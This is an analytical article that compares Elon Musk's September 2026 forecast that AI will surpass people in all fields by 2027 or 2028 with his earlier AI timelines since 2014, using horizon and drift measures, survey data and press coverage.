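# Elon Musk's September 2026 forecast that AI will "beat all fields" by 2028, compared with his earlier AI forecasts

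## What Musk said in September 2026 and how to read a dated forecast

For about a decade, Elon Musk has publicly predicted when artificial intelligence (AI) will surpass humans. In September 2026 he made one of his broadest forecasts so far, that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. Several of his earlier dates have already passed, so this forecast can be compared with how those turned out.

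Musk has a stake in whether his forecast comes true. He co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, according to Xataka On's *Elon Musk and Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Are Openly at War*. He now runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, his AI company, which makes the Grok models, according to CoinGape's *Elon Musk Predicts SpaceX AI Could Reach Fable, OpenAI's GPT-6 Level*. In July 2026 he conceded that a rival company, Anthropic, was in front, as Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*.

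### The exchange with François Chollet

Musk made the all-fields forecast in reply to a forecast by François Chollet. Chollet founded Keras, a software library for building neural networks, as The Standard noted in *AI industry will likely face a severe funding shortage next year*, and he co-founded the ARC Prize, a contest of reasoning puzzles that AI systems find hard. He has been critical of the industry, and Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, revisited his complaint that OpenAI had set progress back five to ten years by drawing everyone into large language models.

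In May 2021 Chollet forecast in a Twitter thread that nearly every branch of science would in effect become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. His examples included physics, chemistry, biology, medicine and archaeology, and he expected simulation and large-scale data to drive the change. When he reshared the thread in September 2026, he wrote that the idea had met a good deal of pushback in 2021 and was now "looking obvious by the day".

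"AI will beat all fields by the end of next year", Musk wrote, "or maybe 2028, at the latest". He called this timeline conservative. Mehta quotes this wording in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, an article in the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal.

Musk's post went up no later than 09:41 Moscow time on 23 September, when the Russian technology site iXBT published Jin (2026), *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, which credited the Indian outlet Firstpost as a source. That was 06:41 UTC, still late evening on 22 September in California. Since two newsrooms needed time to notice the post and write about it, 22 September is the most likely date, at least in American time zones. An error of one day would not affect anything below.

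Musk and Chollet forecast different things, although Musk implied, by calling Chollet conservative, that they disagreed only about timing. Chollet's model was the company that becomes a technology company. In 2000, people might have laughed at a prediction that most companies would do so, but twenty years later Walmart and FedEx depend heavily on software, while still running shops and moving parcels. Archaeology could likewise depend on computing and still have archaeologists in charge. Nothing in Chollet's thread requires a machine that is better at archaeology than they are, whereas Musk's claim does, or requires something close to it.

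If AI outdid every physicist, physics would presumably run on computers, so Chollet's forecast would largely come true if Musk's did. But physics could run on computers for a century without Musk's forecast coming true. Mehta pointed to AI's part in protein folding, materials science and climate modelling. These examples support Chollet's forecast but are weak support for Musk's, because a scientist's use of a powerful tool doesn't show that the tool is better than the scientist. Mehta saw the difference and described Musk's as the much stronger claim. Jin treated the two forecasts as the same by writing that Musk had confirmed Chollet's.

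The gap in dates is also smaller than the decade or two suggested by Chollet's "10 to 20 years" and Musk's "the end of next year." Chollet made his forecast in May 2021, more than five years before Musk replied, so his window runs from May 2031 to May 2041. Musk's fallback date, the end of 2028, is about two and a half years before that window opens.

### Is the timeline shrinking?

Mehta presented the post as the latest step in a pattern. She wrote that Musk had "once again brought forward his timeline", and a later heading read that the timeline "keeps shrinking". She cited three earlier forecasts. In 2017, responding to a study that expected AI to outperform humans at everything by 2060, Musk put the date at 2030 to 2040. In 2024 he said AI would be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he gave the date as the end of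 2026 or 2027.

The list doesn't support the heading. Musk's predicted date came much closer between 2017 and 2024, but by Davos it had moved later, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026 at the earliest. Mehta wrote that at Davos Musk "moved the date forward again", which is true only if "forward" means later.

A Bengali-language report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo went straight from the 2017 forecast to the one at Davos, leaving out the 2024 forecast. Without it, the predicted dates appear to come steadily nearer.

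The description of Musk's forecast as accelerating was fair when reporters first used it in April 2024. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, wrote that Musk had "accelerated his forecast", and a news summary on Slashdot, *Musk Predicts AI Will Overtake Human Intelligence Next Year*, also described the new date as earlier than his previous ones. Some of the press seems to have kept using the description after his dates had started to move later.

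Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry's promises, had made the opposite charge three weeks before the reply to Chollet. On 31 August 2026, Musk posted that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 (the digital-work forecast). In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) compared this with Musk's April 2024 forecast of an AI smarter than any one human (the single-human forecast) and concluded that all Musk had done was "quietly push back the date, from 2025 to 2027".

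In the same month, one writer said Musk's date was moving closer and another said it was moving further away. Marcus has the better case on the recent dates, but he treats two differently worded forecasts as one. Being smarter than any person may not be the same achievement as doing all digital work superhumanly well. To settle the question, we need all of Musk's dates since 2014, grouped by the kind of event he predicted.

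### The four parts of a forecast

A forecast needs an event, a date, a level of confidence and a test before anyone can judge it. For example, a weather forecaster might give an 80 per cent chance of rain in Leeds on Friday, as measured by the gauge at the airport. Without the gauge, people could disagree about whether drizzle over one suburb counted as rain in Leeds. If she gave no probability, nobody could tell how much a dry Friday should count against her forecast.

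Musk's sentence does best on the date. He named the end of 2027 and added a fallback, and the fallback has a practical effect. If 2027 ends with people still ahead in some field, the forecast will have missed its main date without yet being wrong. It fails only when 2028 is over. (One could read "2028, at the latest" as the start of that year, but the end is the more generous reading and probably the more natural one.)

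Musk gave no probability, so readers have to judge his confidence from his wording. "Will" and "at the latest" are strong, and "maybe" softens only the choice between the two years. Most readers would take the forecast to mean something like 90 per cent or higher. It is firmer than what he said in April 2024, when he introduced the single-human forecast with "my guess is" and added "probably". A single miss is weak evidence of poor judgement in a forecaster who says 60 per cent, since she expects to be wrong four times in ten. It would be stronger evidence against Musk, because he named a latest possible date.

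Musk's phrase "beat all fields" describes the event only in outline, because it omits whom AI will beat. The Russian and Bengali headlines both took it to mean that AI will surpass *people* in all fields, which is very likely what Musk meant. That reading still leaves open which people and which fields, and the forecast's meaning depends heavily on both.

Musk named no examination, judge or result that would decide whether his forecast had come true. His prediction of at least a billion humanoid robots within ten years, which Jin also reported, is more concrete because robots can be counted.

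Critics have tried to make Musk's forecasts testable by offering him bets. An opinion piece in Fortune (2022) offered to bet $500,000 against an earlier forecast. Marcus wrote that he had offered Musk a million-dollar bet on the April 2024 forecast and another on the August 2026 one, and that Musk answered neither time. Such bets are useful because both sides must first agree on what would count as losing. Marcus also took a step towards a test without Musk at the end of 2024, when he proposed ten sample challenges to the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Ordinary people could meet some of them, and only exceptional people could meet the others. Readers may disagree with his choice of challenges, but they can check whether each one has been met.

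Two months after the reply to Chollet, Musk got into a dispute about superintelligence with no agreed test to settle it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century problem about where a certain function equals zero. Two days later, as El Cronista reported in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, Musk posted that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there was still no car that could drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that robots still could not match an untrained eight-year-old. His reply did not undermine the proof, but it applied a different standard for superintelligence from Musk's.

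### AGI, superintelligence, horizon and drift

Superintelligence means AI that clearly exceeds the best humans. Musk and LeCun were arguing over whether it must exceed them at everything or only at some things, which the definition doesn't specify. A mathematical proof can be enough if only some things count, but a machine that can't drive as well as a teenager doesn't qualify if everything does.

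Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, which should be a more modest goal than superintelligence. But no definition is generally agreed, and Musk has used several. Molla, in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*, called it a "squishy term" that Musk typically applies to technology smarter than the smartest human. The Slashdot summary from 2024 explained AGI as tools able to beat the most capable individuals in any domain, which is nearly the same as the all-fields forecast. Both definitions require far more than matching an ordinary person at every task, so when Musk gives a date for AGI, it isn't safe to assume he means something easier than superintelligence.

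A forecast's horizon is the time from the day someone makes it to its target date. The all-fields forecast has a horizon of about 15 months if "by 2028" means by the end of 2027, or about 27 months if it means by the end of 2028.

Drift measures how the named date moves when the same person forecasts the same event again. It is the number of years by which the date moves later for each year that passes:

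drift = (new date − old date) ÷ (time between the two forecasts)

In an invented example, an engineer says in January 2020 that a bridge will open in January 2024, a horizon of four years. In January 2022 she says it will open in January 2025, a horizon of three. The predicted opening has slipped by one year in two, so the drift is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. A friendly reporter could accurately write that her timeline has shrunk from four years to three, and a hostile one that she has put the opening back by a year.

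If she had kept to January 2024, the drift would be 0. If she had said January 2026, the drift would be 1, and the bridge would still be four years away, as it was at the start. The drift is negative if the forecast date moves earlier, and above 1 if the opening is getting further away.

The horizon shrinks whenever drift is below 1. A fixed date gets a year closer every year even if the forecaster never changes her mind, so a shorter horizon is poor evidence that she has become more optimistic. The date itself has to move earlier to show that, as Musk's did between 2017 and 2024.

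The calculation works only if both dates are for the same event. If the engineer's second date were for the footpath alone, the 0.5 would be meaningless. Musk has given dates for AI smarter than any one human, for AI smarter than all humans combined (the all-humans forecast), for all digital work and now for all fields. The dates for each of these have to be compared separately to tell which way that forecast has moved.

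## Forecasts from 2014 to 2023

In November 2014, Musk left a comment warning about advanced AI on Edge.org, a website for essays by scientists and technologists, under a piece featuring the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He wrote that AI was growing "at a pace close to exponential" and that only people with direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, knew how fast. He placed the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" in "the five year timeframe", then added "10 years at most". According to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, he had meant the comment to stay private, and it soon disappeared.

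Counting from the date of the comment, Musk's forecast was for November 2019, or November 2024 at the latest. But he was forecasting danger, and AI could become dangerous well before it surpasses humans. He also forecast a risk, which can be real even in a year when nothing goes wrong, so it's hard to say what would have proved him wrong. The comment shows how soon he expected trouble, but it can't be counted as his first date for AI surpassing humans.

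There are two versions of this short text. SlashGear quotes Musk as writing "artificial general intelligence", while International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* has "artificial intelligence". The difference matters little here because in both versions he adds that he doesn't mean narrow AI, the kind built for a single task such as chess. In the later forecasts, differences in wording sometimes change the predicted event or year.

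### The 2017 reply and the survey behind it

In June 2017 New Scientist tweeted an article headlined "AI will be able to beat us at everything by 2060, say experts", as Futurism's *Elon Musk Thinks AI Will Beat Humans at Everything by 2030* reported. Musk replied, "Probably closer to 2030 to 2040 imo", and argued that 2060 "would be a linear extrapolation, but progress is exponential". Futurism dated the reply 5 June, but copies of the tweet are dated 6 June, presumably because of time zones. In a second tweet Musk said he hoped he was wrong, according to International Business Times' *Will Robots Take Your Job?*.

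His horizon was therefore 13 to 23 years, but several outlets reported only the near end. Futurism wrote "by 2030", Teslarati ran the headline *Musk predicts AI will be better than humans at everything in 2030*, and Fox News wrote that computers would outmatch people "within just 13 years". The International Business Times used 30 years in its headline, which matches neither end of the range. If the forecast has not come true by the end of 2030, anyone relying on the first three reports will judge Musk wrong a decade before his range ends.

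The experts in New Scientist's headline were 352 machine-learning researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed them in May and June 2016. They were about a fifth of the 1,634 people contacted, all of whom had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences.

Grace and colleagues asked most of them about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that drafted better contracts than any lawyer but cost more to run would not qualify. The researchers adapted the definition from an earlier survey and deliberately made it stricter. The earlier survey had asked only about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person. Fortune (2022), in a list of Musk's predictions, described the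 2060 milestone more loosely, as AI doing any task "as well or better than humans", and did not mention cost.

Each researcher supplied three points, for example the years by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. The average reached 50 per cent after 45 years, in 2061, which is close to New Scientist's figure of 2060. It reached 10 per cent after nine years, in 2025.

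A smaller group answered a different question, about when all *occupations* would be fully automatable. The survey defined this as the point when, for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and ..." than people. The group's forecast was 122 years, or 2138.

These two answers are very hard to reconcile. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the surgeon's job too. So full automation, as defined here, should arrive no later than HLMI, but the researchers placed it 77 years later. Slow adoption and patients' preference for human surgeons can't explain the gap, because the question was only whether such machines could be built. The choice of average explains a little of it, since the median answer for full automation was 100 years. The survey assigned its questions at random, so it's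 unlikely that the smaller group happened to contain the pessimists.

Asking about "all occupations" instead of "every task" pushed the forecast date back by most of a century, when it should have made no difference or pulled the date earlier. Respondents may have thought of a list of exercises when they read "every task" and of nurses, priests and prime ministers when they read "all occupations".

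A subtler change in the question's wording also affected the forecasts. Some researchers had to name the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of existing, and others had to give its chance of existing by a given year. In Grace and colleagues' regression, those who named years expected HLMI roughly 30 per cent sooner. Phrasing affected even machine-learning researchers filling in a careful questionnaire, so a shift of a few years between two of Musk's remarks could come from phrasing alone.

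Musk's range was less of an outlier than the headlines suggested. The researchers gave HLMI a one-in-ten chance of arriving by a date five years before his earliest. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it in 30 years, or 2046, six years after the end of his range, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74 years. The 44-year gap between these two groups was far larger than the gap between Musk and the more optimistic group.

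However, Musk was wrong to object that the 2060 date was a linear extrapolation. It summarized people's opinions, and those people were free to assume exponential progress. Two thirds of them thought the field had moved faster in the second half of their careers than in the first.

### "Less than five years", then 2029

By July 2020 Musk's date was much closer. He told Maureen Dowd of the New York Times, in an interview also published in The Irish Times as *Elon Musk*, that his work with AI at Tesla made him confident that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans". He expected this to take "less than five years". He predicted that things would "get unstable or weird" by then, but not that there would be a catastrophe.

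The interview was published on the last weekend of July, so the forecast's deadline was July 2025. No such AI existed by then. The deadline was also about five to fifteen years earlier than the range he gave in 2017.

News agencies altered this forecast almost at once. OrissaPOST's *Artificial Intelligence will beat humans in 5 years, says Elon Musk* (2020), a report from the Indian agency IANS, said that AI would become vastly smarter than "any human" and overtake us "by 2025". Musk had said "humans", not "any human", and had not named a calendar year. An AI could be vastly smarter than people in general and still be worse than the best of them at something. The agency's wording resembles his 2024 forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human, so relying on it would date that kind of forecast four years too early.

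Two years later, Musk moved the date back to 2029. On 30 May 2022, during a heated Twitter debate about whether AGI was imminent, he wrote to Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that "2029 feels like a pivotal year" and that he would "be surprised if we don't have AGI by then". He also hoped for people on Mars. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) quoted the post and called it possibly his most ridiculous prediction yet.

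If "by then" includes all of 2029, the horizon is about seven and a half years. In the roughly two years between the forecasts, his horizon grew from under five years to more than seven, instead of shrinking to about three.

The two forecasts are about different events, which makes the change of date stranger. AGI, in the usual sense, is the lower bar, because a machine vastly smarter than humans would surely count as AGI. The 2020 forecast therefore implied AGI by the middle of 2025, yet in 2022 Musk gave it at least four more years. He may have become more cautious, or he may have meant something harder than usual by AGI, which he didn't define. He may also never have had a settled date, since people don't usually say "feels like" when they report a calculation.

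Gary Marcus responded to the post by offering Musk the first of his bets. In an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus called Musk's record on precise timelines "spotty" and cited his promises about self-driving cars. Marcus staked $100,000, the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched him, and others raised the pool to $500,000.

Musk had left AGI undefined, so Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote a definition for the bet. As Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, set it out, an AI would have to pass at least three of five tests:

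- follow a film and explain its characters and their motives
- answer questions about a novel that go beyond the literal text
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- translate arbitrary published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Only the cooking required a body, so Musk could have won the bet with an AI that ran only on a computer. The bet's terms were easier to meet than the survey's standard, under which a machine had to be better than people at every task.

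### Two forecasts in one week of July 2023

Musk next forecast, on the evening of Wednesday 12 July 2023, that superintelligence was five or six years away. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* reported that he said this in an audio conversation on Twitter with two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher. He had announced xAI the same day. The forecast is easy to attribute to the wrong event because TechCentral, for one, reported it in the same article as the new company and mentioned a launch talk on 14 July, where Musk gave a different forecast.

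Musk told the congressmen that he would be surprised not to see digital superintelligence "in roughly the five- or six-year timeframe", which means between July 2028 and July 2029. Khanna remarked on how soon that was. Musk then defined the term, which was unusual for him. Fox Business' *Elon Musk says ‘digital superintelligence’ could exist in 5–6 years* gives his definition as "smarter than any human, at anything". He called being smarter than all humans put together "a higher bar", partly because people have computers and phones to help them, and gave no date for it.

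At the xAI launch talk, Musk said that his guess for AGI was roughly the same as that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had long forecast it for 2029, give or take a year. The machine-made transcript on Readwise garbles this sentence and gives the name as "Roy Rayco", but a listener's notes in the forum thread *Elon Musk Announces xAI* identify him as Kurzweil. CTech's *Elon Musk's new mission* left out the margin and wrote that xAI aimed to build full AGI by 2029.

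In forecasts made within three days of each other, Musk put superintelligence in 2028 or 2029 and AGI between 2028 and 2030. As the terms are usually used, AGI should come first, so he seems to have been using both for much the same thing.

Musk's date for AGI was 2029 in his May 2022 post to Dorsey, and it was still 2029 in July 2023, almost fourteen months later.

At the launch, Musk also named a partial test for AGI. He argued that nothing deserved the name until it had "solved at least one fundamental question", as humans had done many times. "Where's that Riemann hypothesis solution?" he asked. "I don't see it." Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, well before Musk's 2029 date. That doesn't make Claude AGI by Musk's account, since he called solving such a question only "one key threshold". Grace and colleagues had asked about a broader ability,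 AI that routinely proves theorems fit for top mathematics journals without help, and the median answer was 43 years, or about 2059.

Musk told the audience that the AI of the day, running on ten megawatts of processors, could not write a better novel than a good human, who uses only about ten watts for higher thought, a millionth of the power. He added that when you ask the best systems how to improve a rocket engine or a battery, "you just get nonsense".

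### The DealBook interview

In early November 2023, Musk discussed AI on stage with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. He expected something "smarter than the smartest human", according to Inquirer's later *Elon Musk*. He also expected a time when nobody would need a job, but found it hard to say exactly when that would be. Taylor (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*, reported the same conversation and correctly gave no deadline in the headline.

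Four weeks later, Musk gave a date for AGI when Andrew Ross Sorkin of the New York Times interviewed him at the paper's DealBook summit on 29 November (Meyer, 2023, *Elon Musk admits X is on death row*). Sorkin reminded Musk that he had admitted to overstating how quickly things would happen, and asked how quickly he expected AGI.

Musk first clarified what "this" meant, and Sorkin agreed to "smarter than the smartest human at anything". According to the transcript in Rev's *DealBook Summit 2023 Elon Musk Interview*, Musk again set aside the higher standard of being smarter than all humans with their computers. He then described an AI that could make discoveries in physics, come up with new technology or "write as good a novel as, say, JK Rowling". "We're less than three years from that point", he said. That deadline, 29 November 2026, has now passed.

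Two of these examples closely match his complaints in July that AI could not write a good novel or help design a rocket engine. He was now predicting that AI would rival Rowling and invent new technology in under three years. For comparison, the survey's median forecast for an AI-written book or story to make the New York Times best-seller list was 33 years, or 2049.

Musk's forecasts to Khanna and Gallagher and at DealBook are the easiest to compare in these ten years, because he defined the event in nearly the same words both times. In July he told Khanna and Gallagher that he expected it between mid-2028 and mid-2029. At DealBook in late November he expected it before the end of November 2026. In four and a half months, the date had moved at least a year and a half earlier, and possibly more than two and a half years earlier. That is a drift of about −4 to −7, although the short interval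 inflates the ratio. A change of wording can't explain the shift, so either something that autumn persuaded him that AI was much closer, or his dates could vary by a couple of years from one conversation to the next.

He made a looser forecast in the same interview. When Sorkin asked about the use of copyrighted text to train AI, Musk replied that "by the time these lawsuits are decided, we'll have digital God". The deadline depends on when the courts rule, and he didn't explain what would qualify as a digital god.

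Much of the press reported this simply as a forecast of AGI. A New York Times summary, archived by News Sniffer, said Musk expected "so-called artificial general intelligence" in less than three years and described it as problem-solving like the human brain. Rowan Cheung, who runs an AI newsletter, wrote on 1 December that Musk had predicted AGI in less than three years, in a post that U.Today reproduced. Cheung also mentioned the novel and the physics. The label had some basis, since Sorkin had asked about AGI, but solving problems like a human brain is a far lower standard than beating the smartest human at anything.

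### The horizons compared

The table gives the horizon of each dated forecast, counted from the day Musk made it or, for 2017, from the calendar year.

| When | Event | Date implied | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Risk of "something seriously dangerous" | November 2019, or 2024 at most | 5 to 10 years |
| June 2017 | AI beats humans at everything | 2030 to 2040 | 13 to 23 years |
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | Before late July 2025 | Under 5 years |
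| May 2022 | AGI | By the end of 2029 | About 7½ years |
| 12 July 2023 | AI smarter than any human at anything | July 2028 to July 2029 | 5 to 6 years |
| 14 July 2023 | AGI | 2029, give or take a year | About 5½ to 7½ years |
| 29 November 2023 | AI smarter than the smartest human at anything | Before 29 November 2026 | Under 3 years |

From 2017 to the end of 2023, the time left until Musk's predicted date fell from between 13 and 23 years to under three. Some of that drop came from the passage of time, since a fixed forecast of 2030 would have been seven years away by 2023. Musk also moved the date itself, from 2030 at the earliest to 2026 at the latest. Measured from 2040, the end of his 2017 range, it moved by 14 years.

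Almost all of the fall in the horizon had happened by 2020, and the horizon rose again in 2022. Musk had first predicted a date in 2025, then postponed it to 2029, then moved it most of the way back. Mehta's list of earlier forecasts skips from 2017 to 2024, so the predicted date appears to move steadily earlier from 2040.

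## Forecasts from 2024 to September 2026

In 2023 Musk predicted when AI would be smarter than the smartest human, but not when it would be smarter than all humans together. From March 2024 he gave dates for both, often in a single post or answer. He gave the years 2025 and 2029 on the same day for these two different events, so the gap between them does not mean he delayed a forecast by four years.

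### 2024: "the end of next year"

Ray Kurzweil told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI would match any person by 2029, a forecast he had first made in 1999 and still called conservative. Musk disagreed in a post on X, which Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of AI predictions, dates to 13 March 2024. He wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" and that by 2029 it would probably be smarter than all humans combined, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*. Eight months earlier, at the launch of xAI, Musk had said his own guess for AGI was about the same as Kurzweil's. He now thought AI would probably surpass any single human in 2025, four years before Kurzweil's date for AI matching one.

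On 8 April Musk repeated both forecasts in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and gave two slightly different dates for AI surpassing any single human. He guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", The Irish Times (2024) reported. He also defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and said it would come "probably next year, within two years", according to BusinessLIVE (2024).

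Two years from that day is 8 April 2026. BusinessLIVE reported the answer as "probably by next year, or by 2026", and Tangermann's *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years, AI Will Be Smarter* gave only 2026. Depending on the report, the deadline from this one interview was the end of 2025, April 2026 or some time in 2026. The choice of deadline affects how far Musk's forecasts appear to have drifted.

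Musk's argument was mostly about hardware. In the longer passage that Marcus quotes, Musk told Tangen that the computing hardware dedicated to AI was growing tenfold "at least every nine months", with many software breakthroughs on top. At that pace, the hardware would grow about 200-fold by the end of 2025 and more than four-million-fold in five years. But Musk didn't say how much hardware it takes to outdo a person, so the same growth rate would fit a forecast of the end of 2027 about as well as one of the end of 2025.

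According to The Irish Times, Musk also made the forecast conditional on the supply of electricity and hardware keeping up with demand. He could use that condition as an excuse if the forecast is wrong, but it would be a weak one because the March post didn't include it.

A month later, in May 2024, Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI Studio, asked on X how long it would be until AGI. Musk replied "Next year", without his earlier hedges. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) later reported the exchange.

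In late October, he told an investment summit in Riyadh that within the next year or two AI would be able to do anything a human can do (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). That means between October 2025 and October 2026. The nearer end is close to the date he gave Tangen and the further end is about six months later, but a forecast of "a year or two" is too rough to read much into so small a change.

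In December 2024, Musk posted that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would "superset the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025", as quoted by RT, the Russian state broadcaster. His predicted date had hardly changed since March, but he seems to have become more confident in it.

### 2025 and 2026: the date moves

Musk next gave a date in June 2025, at an event in San Francisco for computer science students and recent graduates. Y Combinator's *Join us at AI Startup School* gives the event's dates as 16 and 17 June. Musk told the audience that digital superintelligence might arrive in 2025 and, if it didn't, would certainly arrive in 2026. He was now less confident about the end of 2025, which he had earlier called increasingly likely.

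Three months later, Musk had dropped 2025 from his forecast. He said on the All-In podcast that AI could be smarter than any single human as soon as 2026. The Singju Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on All-In Podcast* (2025) dates the interview to 10 September.

In December 2025 Musk told xAI's staff that the company might reach AGI as soon as 2026. Business Insider first reported the remark, and Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Has an Optimistic Message for xAI Staff* added that he had linked the date to the company's next model, Grok 5. This claim is narrower than the others because it is about one company, so a rival reaching AGI would not fulfill it. He was also trying to encourage his employees, and told them that xAI could beat its competitors if it survived the next two to three years.

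At Davos on 22 January 2026, Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, asked Musk to look 10 or 20 years ahead. Musk said he didn't know what would happen in 10 years. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he thought there might be AI "smarter than any human by the end of this year" and added "I would say no later than next year".

At Davos, Musk said AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and he treated the end of 2027 as the limit. "Might" is weaker than the "probably" he used in April 2024. Reporting that he predicted this for the end of 2026 mistakes the optimistic end of his range for his forecast.

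Musk gave the next forecast on 28 April 2026, while testifying in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning the company's founding mission as a nonprofit. He told the jury that AGI is the point where AI becomes as smart as any human or smarter, and said, "My guess is AI will probably be smarter than any human... next year" (quoted in Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

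This quotation is almost word for word his post of March 2024, apart from the added "my guess". Both times he said that AI would "probably be smarter than any" human "next year", which meant 2025 the first time and 2027 the second. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he expected such AI "as soon as next year", which makes 2027 the earliest date, whereas in the quotation it is his best guess.

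In June he forecast a higher level of capability, saying at an event covered by NDTV that AI "unequivocally smarter than humans in every way, including in innovation" was probably no more than a year or two away. NDTV called this consistent with his timeline for AGI. That is roughly true of his April testimony but less so of his January forecast at Davos, because two years from June 2026 is June 2028, half a year past the limit he set there.

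On 31 August, in a reply to a post by Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel, Musk forecast that AI would do all digital work superhumanly well within sixteen months. He excluded anything that requires "shaping atoms", a phrase he had also used in January on the Moonshots podcast. Leaving such work aside, he said then, AI could probably do "half or more of those jobs right now", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*.

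In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk may have made a similar forecast with an earlier date. According to a summary on the website Stellar Moments, he expected "digital human emulation" to be solvable by the end of 2026. The summary explains this as an AI that can pass for a particular person on a video call. If Musk instead meant an AI that can do whatever a person can do at a computer, his August forecast set the date a year later and raised the standard from human to superhuman. The table omits the February forecast because a second-hand summary is too weak a source to settle which he meant.

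Three weeks after the digital-work forecast came the reply to Chollet, with its "end of next year" and its fallback of 2028.

The table lists the whole series. Quotation marks show Musk's own words, and the other entries are paraphrases. Each horizon runs to the end of the year he named or, if he gave a number of years, is counted from the day he spoke.

| When | What Musk said | Date named | Horizon (years) |
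|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2024 | "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | 2025 | 1.8 |
| 8 April 2024 | "probably around the end of next year"; "within two years" | End of 2025; April 2026 | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| May 2024 | AGI: "Next year" | 2025 | About 1.6 |
| Late October 2024 | Anything a human can do, within a year or two | October 2025 to October 2026 | 1 to 2 |
| December 2024 | "increasingly likely" by "the end of 2025" | End of 2025 | About 1 |
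| 16–17 June 2025 | Superintelligence perhaps this year, otherwise certainly next year | 2025, or 2026 at the latest | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 10 September 2025 | Smarter than any single human, as soon as next year | 2026 | 1.3 |
| December 2025 | xAI might reach AGI as soon as 2026 | 2026 | About 1 |
| 22 January 2026 | "by the end of this year"; "no later than next year" | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 0.9 to 1.9 |
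| 28 April 2026 | "probably be smarter than any human... next year" | 2027 | 1.7 |
| June 2026 | "in every way", "not more than a year or two away" | June 2027 to June 2028 | 1 to 2 |
| 31 August 2026 | "anything digital", "by the end of next year" | End of 2027 | 1.3 |
| 22 September 2026 | "all fields", "by the end of next year or maybe 2028" | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | 1.3 to 2.3 |

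The last two rows cover different events from the others, and the rows for June 2026 and Riyadh also depart from the usual wording. Still, the horizons are similar, and in thirteen forecasts over two and a half years, Musk never placed the nearer date more than 1.8 years away.

### AI smarter than all humans combined

Musk's wording varies more when he talks about humanity as a whole. In the March 2024 post, he wrote that AI would be "smarter than all humans combined". He told Tangen that the total "sentient compute" of AI would "probably exceed all humans in 5 years". The Irish Times took this to mean that AI's capabilities would exceed those of all humans. Morris reported that AI would be smarter than "every human on earth", which could equally mean each person individually. If it does, Morris's article gives two dates for the same event, more than three years apart.

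In Riyadh, Musk said AI would be able to do anything a human can do in one or two years, and that it would take "probably three years from that point" to do "what all humans can do combined". That puts the second milestone between October 2028 and October 2029.

In the December 2024 post, Musk gave his earliest date for AI surpassing all humans, "maybe" 2027 or 2028. He also put the probability that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at close to 100 per cent. He rarely gives a probability, and this one makes it possible to tell whether he later became less sure.

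On the Moonshots podcast, whose transcript The Singju Post (2026) dates to 6 January 2026, Musk still said that AI would surpass all humans combined by 2030. Sixteen days later at Davos, he said "probably by 2030 or 2031, call it five years from now". This is inconsistent with his near certainty about 2030 a year earlier, unless something had made him less confident, and he didn't mention having changed his mind.

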